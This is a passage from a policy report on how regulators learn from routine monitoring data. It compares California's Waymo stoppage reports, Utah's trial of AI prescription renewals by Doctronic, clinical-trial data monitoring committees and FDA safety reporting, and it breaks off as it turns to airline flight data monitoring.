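The approval probably could not have depended on the reports. Staff had to decide whether Waymo's updated passenger safety plan contained everything the rules required, and that task would have been the same if Waymo had logged 10,000 stops instead of 1,593. Staff rejected San Diego's objection as outside their authority, partly because the DMV is responsible for the safety of the cars on public roads. So the CPUC had detailed stoppage data but little power to act on what they showed about driving, while the DMV, which could restrict the fleet, had no routine stoppage reports of its own until its 2026 rules. The CPUC had expected this in 2024, when it wrote that its data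 might be useful to other agencies. The data can help the DMV only if CPUC staff pass them on and someone at the DMV reads them.

Waymo has also asked the CPUC to let operators with at least three years of driverless paid service report once a year, as ride-hailing companies already do. Established fleets may need less attention than new ones, but with yearly reports, a problem in January might not appear in a routine report until the following year.

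### How Europe ties reports to approval

UN and EU rules for automated driving also require manufacturers to report periodically on vehicles in service, but they tie the reports more closely to a decision. Under the EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, manufacturers report to the authority that approved the vehicle type, and the reports are meant to show whether the system performs on the road as it did in the pre-approval assessment. Manufacturers must report serious safety problems sooner. The authority therefore has a specific claim to check and the power to act if it proves false, both of which the CPUC largely lacked after the blackout.

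The CPUC's approach also has an advantage, because the agency receives a record of each trip and each long stop, which its staff could use to test a company's account. A European manufacturer mostly supplies its own analysis of its vehicles' performance. After the blackout, a manufacturer reporting under the European model would have had to explain whether 1,593 stops were consistent with its safety case, whereas the CPUC had the data to work that out itself.

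## What did monthly reports reveal about Utah's AI prescribing trial?

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs a regulatory sandbox, and since January 2026 it has let the company Doctronic use AI to renew patients' existing prescriptions. Doctronic reports to the office every month, and the office can act on those reports, a power the CPUC largely lacked after the blackout. It can impose extra safeguards, and it can end the trial at any time, for any reason.

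In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce called the trial the country's first state-approved programme to let an AI system legally take part in prescription renewal decisions.

### How the trial works

Doctronic and the state signed the terms in October 2025, and the state published them as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). A patient proves their identity online and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or label. The system checks Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records, for a newer prescription. A chatbot then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health. If all seems well, the AI recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it passes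 the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances.

The original list had about 190 drugs, including antidepressants, contraceptives, blood pressure tablets and blood thinners. The state's licensing division agreed not to enforce its unlicensed-practice rules against the AI's renewals as long as Doctronic keeps to the agreement. Patients who are harmed can still sue.

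Human review shrinks in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor licensed in Utah checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors check every renewal after it goes there. From then on, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a 10% sample, but the signed agreement requires a review of every decision.

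The first threshold is 250 patients in total, with no minimum for any drug or class of drug. Spread evenly over 190 drugs, that is little more than one patient each. Some drugs are far more common than others, so many probably had no patients. The agreement sorts the drugs into at least nine classes. If it had required 250 patients in each class, doctors would have had to check the renewals of more than 2,000 patients before the AI could work without prior approval.

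### What Doctronic has to report

Each month Doctronic must report how many requests its AI accepted and how many it denied, how many of each a doctor reviewed, and how often the doctor agreed with the AI. The report must also include user complaints, trends the company's own doctors have noticed, and excerpts from a random sample of successful and unsuccessful cases. The office can ask for any other relevant information.

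On paper, these requirements are better than those of most schemes described so far. The counts supply the exposure data that federal crash data lack. Separate agreement rates for acceptances and denials matter because a wrong acceptance can hurt a patient, while a wrong denial usually causes a delay. The excerpts also give officials a chance to notice failures nobody had thought to count.

The main weakness is in tracking what happens to patients after a renewal. Doctronic must report any harm from a renewal that it learns of, but if a patient taking a renewed blood thinner bleeds internally and goes to a hospital, the agreement doesn't require the hospital to tell Doctronic. The chatbot asks returning patients about new side effects, so the company should hear of milder problems at the next renewal, but it is less likely to hear from someone who became too ill to come back.

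The office and the company also agreed to change the scope of the data. About three months into the trial, the office wrote in a status update in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had received two monthly reports, which it considered substantially compliant. The reports would start with core safety measures and add economic and public health outcomes later, including effects on particular groups of patients. At the launch, according to Medical Economics (2026), officials had said they would track whether patients got refills on time and kept taking their medicine, along with access, satisfaction, safety, workflow and cost.

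There is a reasonable case for the delay, because while a doctor checks every renewal, figures on speed and cost give little indication of how an automated service would perform. But the office will have no early figures to compare with later ones. It acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit so far, only anecdotes about help in several languages and round-the-clock availability.

### The first five months

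In May 2026, the office published results for the first five months. Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget, in *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, both reported the main percentages. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review each recommendation agreed 91% of the time. In the other 9%, the first doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and a second doctor reviewed the case. Between them, the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

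The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor. Doctors thought passing them on was right in 69% of those cases and overly cautious in the rest. Here are the percentages as whole numbers.

| Out of every 100 requests | Number |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first doctor agreed | 66 |
| AI recommended renewal, the first doctor wanted more information, but the second approved | 4 |
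| AI recommended renewal and neither doctor approved | 2 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor, who thought this was right | 19 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor, who thought this was overly cautious | 9 |

Neither outlet gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small. The trial was still in its first phase, which covers 250 patients under the agreement, so the results probably came from no more than about 250 people, unless the office had extended the phase. The number of requests would be somewhat higher because some patients renewed more than one drug.

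If there were 250 requests, the AI would have recommended about 180 renewals, and a 91% agreement rate on those would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 86% to 94%. One month's report would cover about 36 recommended renewals, so the monthly rate could vary between about 80% and 100% by chance alone. An official would learn almost nothing from comparing the March and April percentages, although the individual disagreements would still be worth reading.

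The trial is also moving slowly. In July, six months after the launch, doctors were still reviewing every renewal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), though the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. If it took six months to reach 250 patients, the next 1,000 would take about two years. The agreement lasts 12 months from October 2025 and can be extended once, by up to 12 months. So unless many more patients sign up, the trial will end before its third phase, when the AI would do most of its work without a doctor's check and regulators would have the most to learn.

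### What an agreement rate measures

The doctors' verdicts suggest that about 75 of every 100 renewal requests could have gone through without further checks, counting the 66 that the first doctor approved and the 9 that the AI escalated needlessly. An AI that approved everything would therefore have scored about 75%, which makes the 91% less impressive. Doctronic's AI still did better than that, so it was sorting the cases to some extent.

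The 97% deserves even less weight. The second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the score but never lower it. If the second doctor had also reviewed the approved renewals and questioned 9% of them, both doctors would have approved only 83% of the AI's recommendations. The score would then be 83%, 91% or 97%, depending on whether the rule required approval from both doctors, the first doctor or either one.

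The office's director made a different comparison in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board. According to the slides, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That would be a good benchmark, since even competent doctors disagree about when to ask for a blood test. But testing the claim properly requires two doctors to judge the same full set of cases independently. The published results include second opinions only on disputed cases, and the second doctor overruled the first in about two thirds of those.

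A harder problem is that the doctors judged the renewals using the information the AI had gathered. For example, a hospital might stop a patient's drug because of kidney trouble, but the old prescription stays active in the pharmacy records and the patient doesn't mention that the drug was stopped. If the AI recommends renewal and a doctor reading the same conversation agrees, the monthly report records a success. Doctors noticed that something was missing and asked for it in 9% of cases, but neither they nor the AI will notice a gap that leaves no trace in the conversation.

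The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, evaluating their employer's product. They may have been scrupulous, and a company hoping to expand into other states has reason to catch errors early. The office has begun an independent review of the data, which should show whether outside doctors reach similar verdicts. But if those doctors read the same conversations, they will lack the same information.

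Agreement rates also count every disagreement equally, whether the doctor wanted a routine blood test or had spotted a dangerous interaction. The office went further and reported how risky the disagreements were. Doctronic used a published medical scale to rate the risk in each case where its system and a doctor disagreed, and the worst rating was "minor-to-moderate risk". But Doctronic did the rating itself, and with so few cases a serious error might not have come up. Even 250 patients with no errors would be compatible with a true error rate of up to 1.2%, by the rule of three described earlier.

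Doctronic may also change the system. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests, given how often doctors found it overly cautious. With perfect tuning, the AI would approve the 9 needlessly escalated requests in every 100 and still refer the 19 that needed a doctor. In practice, it would probably approve some of the 19 too. The 91% would then apply to a version that Doctronic no longer used.

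The agreement does not expressly restart the count of 250 patients after such a change, and it does not include a duty like Upstart's to notify the regulator before a significant one. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, warned in a commentary about "scope creep", in which a company changes a tool after adoption with less scrutiny than the tool faced at first. The office does not seem keen on rapid tuning, as it wrote in its data sheet that it was not "rushing" to reduce the caution.

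### A pass mark for the next company

The agreement lists the rates Doctronic must measure in each phase but sets no minimums for them. In a letter discussed below, the state wrote that Doctronic must show consistent safety before the second phase begins. Nobody outside the office can tell from this whether 91% is good enough.

The office set clearer terms for Legion Health, another company with a renewal trial. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with Legion's AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Neither Doctronic's 91% nor its 97% would have met the first threshold. The comparison is rough because the two trials may count a request for more information differently.

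Passing requires more than 98% agreement, which allows at most four disagreements in 250 requests. An AI with a true agreement rate of 99% would pass about nine times in ten, and one with a rate of 97% about once in eight. So the test separates good systems from slightly worse ones fairly well, at least if the doctors are independent. Because the permit depends on a handful of verdicts, it matters a great deal who employs the reviewers.

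The office may have added the thresholds because of what it saw in Doctronic's early reports, which would be a useful kind of regulatory learning. It may equally have been responding to critics or to a better application from Legion.

### What the office changed

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) gave the longest account of its reasoning in its *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026, on whether Doctronic should need access to patients' full health records. The office accepted that the records would help. They can show recent laboratory results, a new diagnosis, a pregnancy or a hospital's decision to stop a drug, none of which reliably appears in pharmacy data. It also accepted that this information matters most for long-term illness, which the trial treats.

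The office considered three options. The first was to allow a renewal only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's records or the patient accepted a free video appointment. The second was to recommend those steps and record the patient's reason for declining them. The third was to change nothing. The office chose the second, arguing that the first would shut out people without a regular doctor, who by one estimate make up 22% of Utah's adults. It also pointed out that other ways of getting a refill rely on limited information. For example, a pharmacist in Utah can already give an emergency refill, sometimes for 30 days, without the prescriber's approval.

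One of the office's arguments is weak. It claimed that the drug list already left out the medicines for which full records would matter most. But in the same memorandum it named the tests that help doctors prescribe metformin and statins safely. It later demanded laboratory results before Doctronic renewed certain blood thinners, and a blood test for patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone. All of these drugs had been on the list from the start.

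The office also relied on doctors checking every renewal. Once the second phase begins, doctors will no longer check every renewal before it is issued.

The memorandum cites no figure from Doctronic's monthly reports. The reasons it gives for changing the trial come from elsewhere.

| Change that the office proposed | Reason it gave |
|---|---|
| Remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and similar drugs | Concerns from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards, and advice from clinical experts |
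| Ask patients on blood thinners about bleeding before each renewal, and require regular doctors' visits | The same concerns and advice |
| Encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment | The gaps in pharmacy data |
| Delete the company's claim that nobody can hold it liable for malpractice | The office's own reading of Doctronic's terms of service |

The director's slides later listed versions of most of these changes, including the removal of one drug, as improvements to the trial. They also listed outside validation of Doctronic's figures. That change directly concerns the reports, but it suggests doubts about Doctronic as the source of the figures more than a finding based on them.

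The office also learned from an independent safety test, in which a team deliberately attacked the system and found possible weaknesses. Reports on a month of routine renewals would probably not have revealed them, because ordinary patients rarely try to deceive a chatbot. The office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely, and that firm blocks stopped anyone from obtaining controlled drugs.

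The reports still meet the lenient form of this report's standard for regulatory learning. If doctors had rejected four in ten of the AI's renewals, the office could hardly have let the trial continue unchanged. The figures also gave the office grounds to call the system cautious, where before it had mostly the company's assurances. Doctronic's application had relied on the company's own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's main diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases. That study tested diagnosis, whereas the AI's task in Utah was to decide whether a patient should stay on a drug.

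Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. He thought the state was mostly accepting the company's word in good faith. Doctors could have produced some data before the launch by comparing the AI's recommendations with their own on past renewal requests, with no patient depending on the answer. The office would still have needed a live trial to learn whether patients answer a chatbot's questions fully.

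The office acknowledged in the memorandum that it could not yet describe the safety and effectiveness of AI renewals with confidence, partly because it did not know how the people who choose the service differ from other patients. If they are healthier or more organised than average, a good record with them may not carry over to everyone else. The office also counted it in the trial's favour that it was tracking adherence, timeliness and cost. That is hard to reconcile with its earlier statement that most measures of benefit would wait for later phases.

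### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the trial's immediate suspension in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and new interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without that judgement can stay on the wrong treatment for years.

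The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) stated that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal and that practising medical specialists had examined the plan before the launch. It mentioned the monthly reports as a safeguard but quoted no results from them, and invited the board to look at agreement rates and escalations as the data came in.

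The reply was a good answer to the demand for suspension that April, because while a doctor approved each prescription, patients faced little more risk than with an ordinary online clinic. But it did not answer the board's wider objection about what would happen once doctors stopped approving each one.

The invitation to see the data was also less generous than it sounds, because the proposal attached to the agreement already committed Doctronic to sharing its benchmark results with the state medical board. The board's members prescribe these drugs and could have spotted a worrying case among the random excerpts. The office and the board have since set up a joint working group, according to Fierce Healthcare.

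Other groups supported the board's position. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) told the office that renewals often depend on individual judgement and that it should not treat them as low-risk paperwork. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

The underlying disagreement is whether a renewal is routine administration, as Doctronic argued in its application, or a small medical examination. Agreement rates can't settle this, because relying on them means assuming that the conversation contains enough information to judge. The state could get better evidence by following patients who renewed through the AI and similar patients who renewed in the usual way, and comparing their hospital visits, missed doses and drugs that a doctor later had to stop. Doctronic's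 monthly reports don't include such a comparison, though the office's plan to add public health outcomes could provide part of it.

### From renewals to first prescriptions

The office has allowed more trials without waiting for that evidence. In October 2026 it approved an AI from Nolla Health that writes first-time prescriptions for acne, with three stages of review by doctors, according to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). A few days later, Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026) listed four trials, by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reported that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on.

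Doctronic's results offer limited support for letting AI write first prescriptions. In a renewal, a human doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, and the patient has usually taken it for a while. A first prescription depends on getting the diagnosis right. Acne is a sensible place to begin because a mistake will usually do less harm than one with a blood thinner, but the office will need new evidence to judge Nolla's system.

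In slides, the director asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals and listed four possible long-term ways to regulate medical AI. These included licensing it somewhat like a doctor and requiring evidence from structured, monitored clinical trials.

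## How do clinical trials turn routine data into decisions?

One option Utah's director gave the medical board was to require evidence from structured, monitored clinical trials. Drug companies already run such trials. The sponsor, which is the company or institution responsible for a drug trial, has to file both incident reports and routine reports, and trials are sometimes stopped because of routine data. But the people who read those data most closely don't work for the regulator.

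### Who sees what, and when

Before a trial starts, the sponsor writes a protocol that fixes who can take part, what treatment each group (or "arm") will get, which outcomes the researchers will measure and how they will analyse them. Fixing the outcomes in advance makes it harder to switch later to one that looks better, a practice that a later section covers. In many trials, researchers randomly assign participants to the new drug or to a control arm, which gets a placebo or the usual treatment.

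| Information | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Before the trial | FDA and ethics committees |
| Urgent safety report | Within 7 days for a fatal or life-threatening reaction, 15 days for other serious reactions | FDA and the doctors running the trial |
| Annual report | Yearly | FDA |
| Interim results by arm | On a schedule agreed in advance | Data monitoring committee, if the trial has one |
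| Final results | Within a year of the trial's main completion date | Public, on the website ClinicalTrials.gov |
| Periodic safety report | On a schedule after approval | FDA |

An urgent safety report is an incident report. Before filing one, the sponsor has to check that the event was serious, that the drug's existing safety information did not list it, and that some evidence suggests the drug caused it (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA finalizes safety reporting guidances for sponsors and investigators*).

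The evidence a sponsor needs to suspect that a drug caused an event depends on the event. According to FDA's *Providing Regulatory Submissions in Electronic Format* (2024), one case is enough if the event is rare and doctors strongly associate it with drugs, as with Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin disease. But some older patients will have heart attacks anyway, so the sponsor can suspect the drug only if heart attacks are more common among people taking it than in a control group.

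The annual report is the closest equivalent to the monthly filings in California and Utah. It gives the FDA information on each study of the drug that is continuing or finished in the past year, according to The Pharma Letter's *FDA to align IND annual reporting requirements with wider world*. Many other countries use an international format, the Development Safety Update Report (DSUR), which combines cumulative safety data from trials worldwide. Certara's *The proposed Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Development Safety Update Report* describes the FDA's proposal to replace its own report with a DSUR. A cumulative report makes it easier to notice, for example, that one patient has had liver failure in each of the past four years.

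Companies continue to file periodic reports after approval. The FDA requires these to include a written analysis and the individual cases that were not urgent enough to report at once. In the international version, the company weighs the drug's benefits against its risks. It is hard to establish how often these reports lead to a warning or withdrawal that nothing else would have prompted, and the FDA's own records may not help much. The GAO, the US Congress's auditor, found that the agency lacked reliable information on safety reporting after approval.

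### How a data monitoring committee works

A data monitoring committee is a group of independent experts who look at a trial's accumulating results and can advise stopping it. FDA rules require one only for certain emergency research done without patients' consent. The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), which would replace a 2006 version, strongly recommends one whenever participants risk death or serious illness.

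The sponsor appoints the committee's members, mostly doctors who know the disease, with at least one statistician. The FDA advises against choosing anyone with a continuing financial tie to the sponsor or its direct competitors, apart from the fee for the committee work. People with strong views on the treatment are usually unsuitable too. Before seeing any interim results, the members agree to a charter that sets out the committee's questions, its meetings, the data it will receive and the criteria for stopping the trial early.

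During the trial, an independent statistician prepares a two-part report for the data monitoring committee. The open part covers how the trial is running, including recruitment, drop-outs and late data, and the sponsor can read it and discuss it with the committee. The closed part compares the arms, and normally only the committee and the statistician see it. Even the ethics committees that approved the trial generally don't see it.

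The sponsor is deliberately not told how its drug is doing during the trial. A company that knew its drug was slightly behind might change the dose, the patients it recruited or the outcome it emphasised, and nobody could then trust the final result.

In the closed session, the committee considers whether the treatment is doing more harm than the control, whether its benefit is already clear, and whether the trial still has a reasonable chance of showing any benefit. Members need the benefit data even when worried about harm, because a side effect that would be unacceptable in a useless drug may be tolerable in one that saves lives.

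Testing a trial's data repeatedly makes a false positive more likely. If a drug does nothing and the committee tests the accumulating data five times, at the usual 5% threshold each time, it has about a 14% chance of seeing an effect at least once. Committees therefore demand much stronger evidence before stopping a trial early for benefit. They usually accept weaker evidence of harm, because continuing a harmful trial may injure people.

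A regulator reading monthly reports has a similar problem. If it investigates whenever a figure is unusual enough to occur by chance only one month in 20, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing has changed.

After the closed session, the committee most often advises the sponsor to continue as planned, in a report that may be a single sentence. It can also advise changing the dose, excluding patients at higher risk, warning participants, pausing recruitment or stopping the trial. The sponsor makes the final decision, but it has to tell the FDA promptly if it ends a trial over safety.

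The FDA therefore doesn't read most of this routine data during the trial. It can ask for the committee's records and the interim datasets afterward. Drug trials show that regular review can produce decisions, but the reviewer is usually a small committee overseeing one trial rather than an agency receiving reports from every company.

### What a stopping rule looks like

*Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery* is the protocol for a trial in patients whose bowel cancer has spread to the lining of the abdomen. The control arm has surgery straight away, and the experimental arm has surgery with drug treatment around it. A surgeon, a cancer doctor and a statistician review the data after 80, 160 and 240 patients have finished treatment. The trial stops after the first review if fewer than half of the patients in the experimental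 arm complete the surgery, or if the share with major complications is at least 20% higher than in the control arm.

The complications rule is clear enough to act on, but it is crude. Suppose each arm has 40 patients and 12 in the control arm, or 30%, have major complications. If "20% higher" means 20 percentage points, the trial stops when 20 patients in the experimental arm have major complications. A harmless treatment would trigger the rule only about 3% of the time, but one that raised complications from 30% to 50% would fail to trigger it nearly half the time. If the phrase means a fifth higher, the trial stops at 15 patients, and a harmless treatment would trigger the rule about 30% of the time. The committee presumably knows which meaning it intends, but anyone copying the rule into an AI permit would need to specify it.

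The trial's steering committee makes the final decision on whether to continue. If it rejects any of the monitoring committee's advice, it has to tell the ethics committee.

Other trials give their committees varying amounts of discretion. In *PrEvention of posttraumatic contractuRes with Ketotifen 2 (PERK 2)*, a trial of a drug to prevent stiff joints after an injury, the committee must recommend stopping if any one of several limits is passed, such as more than twice as many fatal or life-threatening reactions linked to the drug. When such reactions are rare, a few cases can pass this limit, since three against one would be enough. The committee for an antibiotic trial described in *Ceftolozane-tazobactam versus meropenem for definitive treatment of bloodstream infection* speaks up when it sees proof "beyond reasonable doubt", which leaves far more to its members' judgement.

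### The hormone trial that stopped early

FDA cites a trial of hormone replacement therapy as an example of planning for a particular harm. The trial's monitoring plan was designed to detect a rise in breast cancer. The trial was part of the Women's Health Initiative, which the US government funded, and gave 16,608 postmenopausal women either oestrogen with progestin or a placebo, mainly to find out whether the hormones prevented heart disease.

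The trial was meant to run for about eight and a half years. In May 2002, after an average of 5.2 years of follow-up, the monitoring committee recommended stopping it. The breast cancer results had crossed the limit set in advance, and an index that combined the main harms and benefits also pointed towards harm.

The investigators published the results that July. There were 38 cases of breast cancer per 10,000 women a year on the hormones and 30 on the placebo. The hormone group also had 7 more heart disease events, 8 more strokes and 8 more blood clots in the lungs per 10,000 women a year, but 6 fewer bowel cancers and 5 fewer hip fractures.

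Doctors could not have found this by watching their own patients. A doctor with 100 women on the hormones would have seen about one extra breast cancer every 12 years. The doctor could not have blamed the hormones for any single cancer, because women on the placebo got breast cancer too. If the sponsor had reported 38 cases per 10,000 women a year, with no control group, a regulator could not have told whether that was high.

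The preset limit also mattered, because an increase of 8 cases per 10,000 is small enough that a committee without one could have kept arguing for another year of data.

### Most urgent reports told the FDA little

Committees base their decisions on tables that others prepare for them. The FDA receives urgent safety reports one case at a time, and its staff have examined how useful those reports are.

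Jarow, Casak and colleagues (2016), in *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative*, judged 22 (14%) of a random sample of 160 urgent reports that companies had sent to the FDA's cancer and blood disease office in 2015 to be informative. Allowing for sampling error, the share among all such reports that year was probably between 9% and 20%.

More than half of the 160 reports concerned side effects already listed in the drug's documents (Mezher, 2016, *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say*). Only 38 met all three criteria for an urgent report, and 16 of those described events that doctors would anticipate in such patients anyway, leaving 22 that described unanticipated events.

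The office received an average of 17,686 urgent reports a year from 2006 to 2014, or roughly 70 every working day. If the sample was typical of those years, about 10 of those 70 were useful. Jarow and colleagues warned that the rest could make it harder to detect real dangers.

The FDA had already tried to cut down useless reports with a 2010 rule that narrowed the definitions, but the number per drug programme rose slightly afterwards. The researchers blamed differences between countries' rules, companies' fear of liability and unclear thresholds for analysing events in groups. A company can get into trouble for failing to report a death, but hardly ever for filing an unnecessary report. Trial staff in Britain interviewed for *Walking the tightrope of justifiable decision‑making* also complained of inconsistent practice between sponsors and between regulators.

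In December 2025 the agency also issued final guidance on sponsors' duties, which replaced its 2012 guidance and includes advice on analysing events in aggregate. Federal Register (2025) traces the new guidance back through drafts from 2015 and 2021. The agency changed the format of reports as well. Companies had been filing them as PDFs, which the FDA called "inefficient and labor intensive" to review and track (Eglovitch, 2024, *FDA shifts IND safety reporting over to FAERS in finalized guidance*). Since 1 April 2026 commercial sponsors have had to submit them as structured data that a computer can sort.

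According to Oncology Practice Management's *FDA perspective on safety reporting of serious adverse events*, a co-author of the study credited a successful pilot for the move to digital filing. Even so, ten years passed between the study and the deadline. Structured files will make useless reports easier to sort, but won't stop companies from sending them. Another sample of 160 reports would show whether the guidance has stopped companies from doing so.

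The study is a good model for other regulators because it was small. The California DMV could have sampled its disengagement reports the same way before it abolished them.

### Results that never appear

Public posting is meant to let everyone else learn from a trial. US law requires sponsors of most trials of FDA-regulated products, other than the earliest-stage ones, to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the main completion date. In March 2026, FDA (2026) wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials with missing or incomplete results. Its analysis found that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered by the law had no results posted.

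That figure needs careful interpretation because the agency didn't disclose the period it examined or the mix of drugs and devices, as King & Spalding's *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov* points out. Some of the letters also seem to have gone to sponsors with valid reasons for delay, according to Citeline's *The FDA and trial results*.

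The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing bad results. In *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, Wicks and Clissold (2026), lawyers who advise companies on FDA rules, attribute missing results mainly to missed deadlines, staff turnover and sponsors that no longer exist. A gap in the record misleads readers whatever caused it, but the cause matters more when a regulator chooses a remedy, since a reminder may work on a forgetful sponsor but not on a dishonest one.

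Some trial results missing from registries are reported elsewhere. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Only 46% had results in a registry, although 81% had reported them somewhere within five years, mostly in journals. Readers who know where to look can find these results, but they are hard to compare when scattered across journals.

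The legal duty to report probably helps. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that about 90% of the trials due to report results had posted none on the registry by October 2020, and US law covered almost none of those. That is far higher than the 30% in the FDA's analysis, though British universities differ in many other ways from the mostly American sponsors the FDA studied.

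Enforcement has been light. Fines can reach $10,000 a day, according to Clinical Leader (2026). But by late April 2026 the FDA had sent only 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and 8 formal notices since 2021, as Wicks and Clissold report. The number of preliminary notices is less than a tenth of the number of trials in its March letters. When campaigners petitioned for fines, the agency agreed to publish the preliminary notices but refused to commit to penalties, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

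### What AI trials lack

None of the AI trials described so far has all the features that made the hormone trial's data usable. The most important feature is a control group, which Utah's monthly reports don't have. Waymo's comparison with human drivers comes closer. Drug researchers would call it a historical or external control. This is weaker than random assignment because the two groups may differ in ways nobody measured.

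The trials also lack a protocol with stopping rules. Neither the California DMV nor Utah's office has published a level of failures at which it would restrict or end a trial, and the CPUC set no such level for stoppages. The closest equivalent is Legion's 98% agreement threshold, but it determines only when the trial may expand, not when it must stop.

AI trials also lack an independent reviewer who must look at the data on a schedule. In Utah, outside review of the data began only after the trial had started. California officials may read the monthly filings, but they also handle permits and rules for every other company. A clinical trial's monitoring committee has to meet, look at the results and put a recommendation in writing, even if it only advises the sponsor to continue, while an agency can leave a report unopened without anyone noticing.

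The FDA notes that a committee can be useful even in a single-arm trial, which has no control group, for instance when researchers compare the results with historical data. Short trials are harder, because a committee may barely have time to meet before everyone has had the treatment. The FDA suggests planned pauses in these trials, and Utah's trial already has natural places for them between its phases.

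### Where the comparison breaks down

Because a drug's chemistry stays the same throughout a trial, the committee in the hormone trial could combine results from women who joined in the first year with results from those who joined later. But a software company can update its system every month, so a committee watching a self-driving fleet might find that the version that caused the harm had been replaced before the committee met.

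Drug researchers change some trials midway, for example by dropping a dose that isn't working. In these trials, called adaptive designs, the protocol says beforehand what may change and on what evidence. An AI company could likewise specify which updates count as minor and which restart the count of cases. It couldn't specify everything, because engineers often don't know what they'll need to fix until the system fails.

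Blinding the sponsor is even harder. A drug company can wait years to see results by arm, and not knowing them protects the trial. An AI company needs to see its system's errors immediately so it can correct them, and keeping engineers from the logs would put people in danger. An outside committee could still withhold the comparison with the control group, but the company would know most of what mattered about the group using its system.

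Harm from AI can also spread faster than harm from a drug. Patients usually react to a drug one at a time, so the damage builds up over months and a committee that meets twice a year can catch it. But one fault in a shared AI system can affect every car or patient at once. San Francisco's blackout stopped Waymo's cars across the affected area in a single evening, too quickly for a committee on a drug trial's timetable to meet and prevent it.

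## Why has aviation learned from ordinary flights?

An airline may go decades without a crash, so it would learn very little from its own accidents alone. Many airlines therefore analyse their ordinary flights all year round, looking for small problems that could one day contribute to a crash. This is called flight data monitoring, or flight operational quality assurance (FOQA) in the United States.

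### From the recorder to the fix

The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), justifies the scheme in a 2026 paper, *Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) Program*. The paper counts 57 operators that take part and describes how the scheme works. Sensors on the aircraft measure values such as speed, height and position, and a recorder stores them. The airline collects the data by wireless link or by removing the storage from the aircraft. Software then converts the raw signals into feet, knots and degrees.

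The software compares each flight with limits the airline sets. It commonly checks for unstable approaches, in which the aircraft is too fast, too high or badly lined up close to the runway. Some software also stores routine measurements from flights that stayed within the limits. Suppose an airline flags any approach flown more than 20 knots too fast. If the typical approach rose from 2 knots too fast to 8, few flights might cross the limit, but the airline could see the increase in the stored measurements.

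Analysts look for patterns in data that carry no names. Only a gatekeeper, normally a member of the pilots' association, can link a flight to its crew. NBAA, a trade body for business aviation, gives an example from a company it calls ABC. In four months the software flagged nine approaches that were too low in the last 200 feet before landing. ABC expects pilots to report any event they think they triggered, but no one had reported any of the nine. The gatekeeper found that all nine happened in good visibility and that the same pilot was in the cockpit for seven. The data did not show which pilot was at the controls, so the gatekeeper had to follow up in person.

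The airline then changes its training or procedures and watches whether the events become less common. If they continue, the FAA expects it to look again for the cause. Sometimes the cause is outside the airline. According to Aviation Week's *Problem Procedures Finder*, US Airways found that one approach to the airport in Charlotte, North Carolina, led to more unstable approaches than others. It used its data to show the FAA that the published procedure was a main factor.

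Airlines must also present their trends to their FAA inspector at least once a quarter, which is the closest equivalent to the monthly reports in California and Utah. The inspector uses these presentations to check that the airline has fixed the problems it found and that the fixes are working. The FAA estimates that preparing the figures takes an airline only 7.5 hours a quarter, because it already produces them every month for its own use. The estimate excludes the recorders and analysts, which cost far more, but the airline has its own reasons to pay for those.

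### Observers in the cockpit

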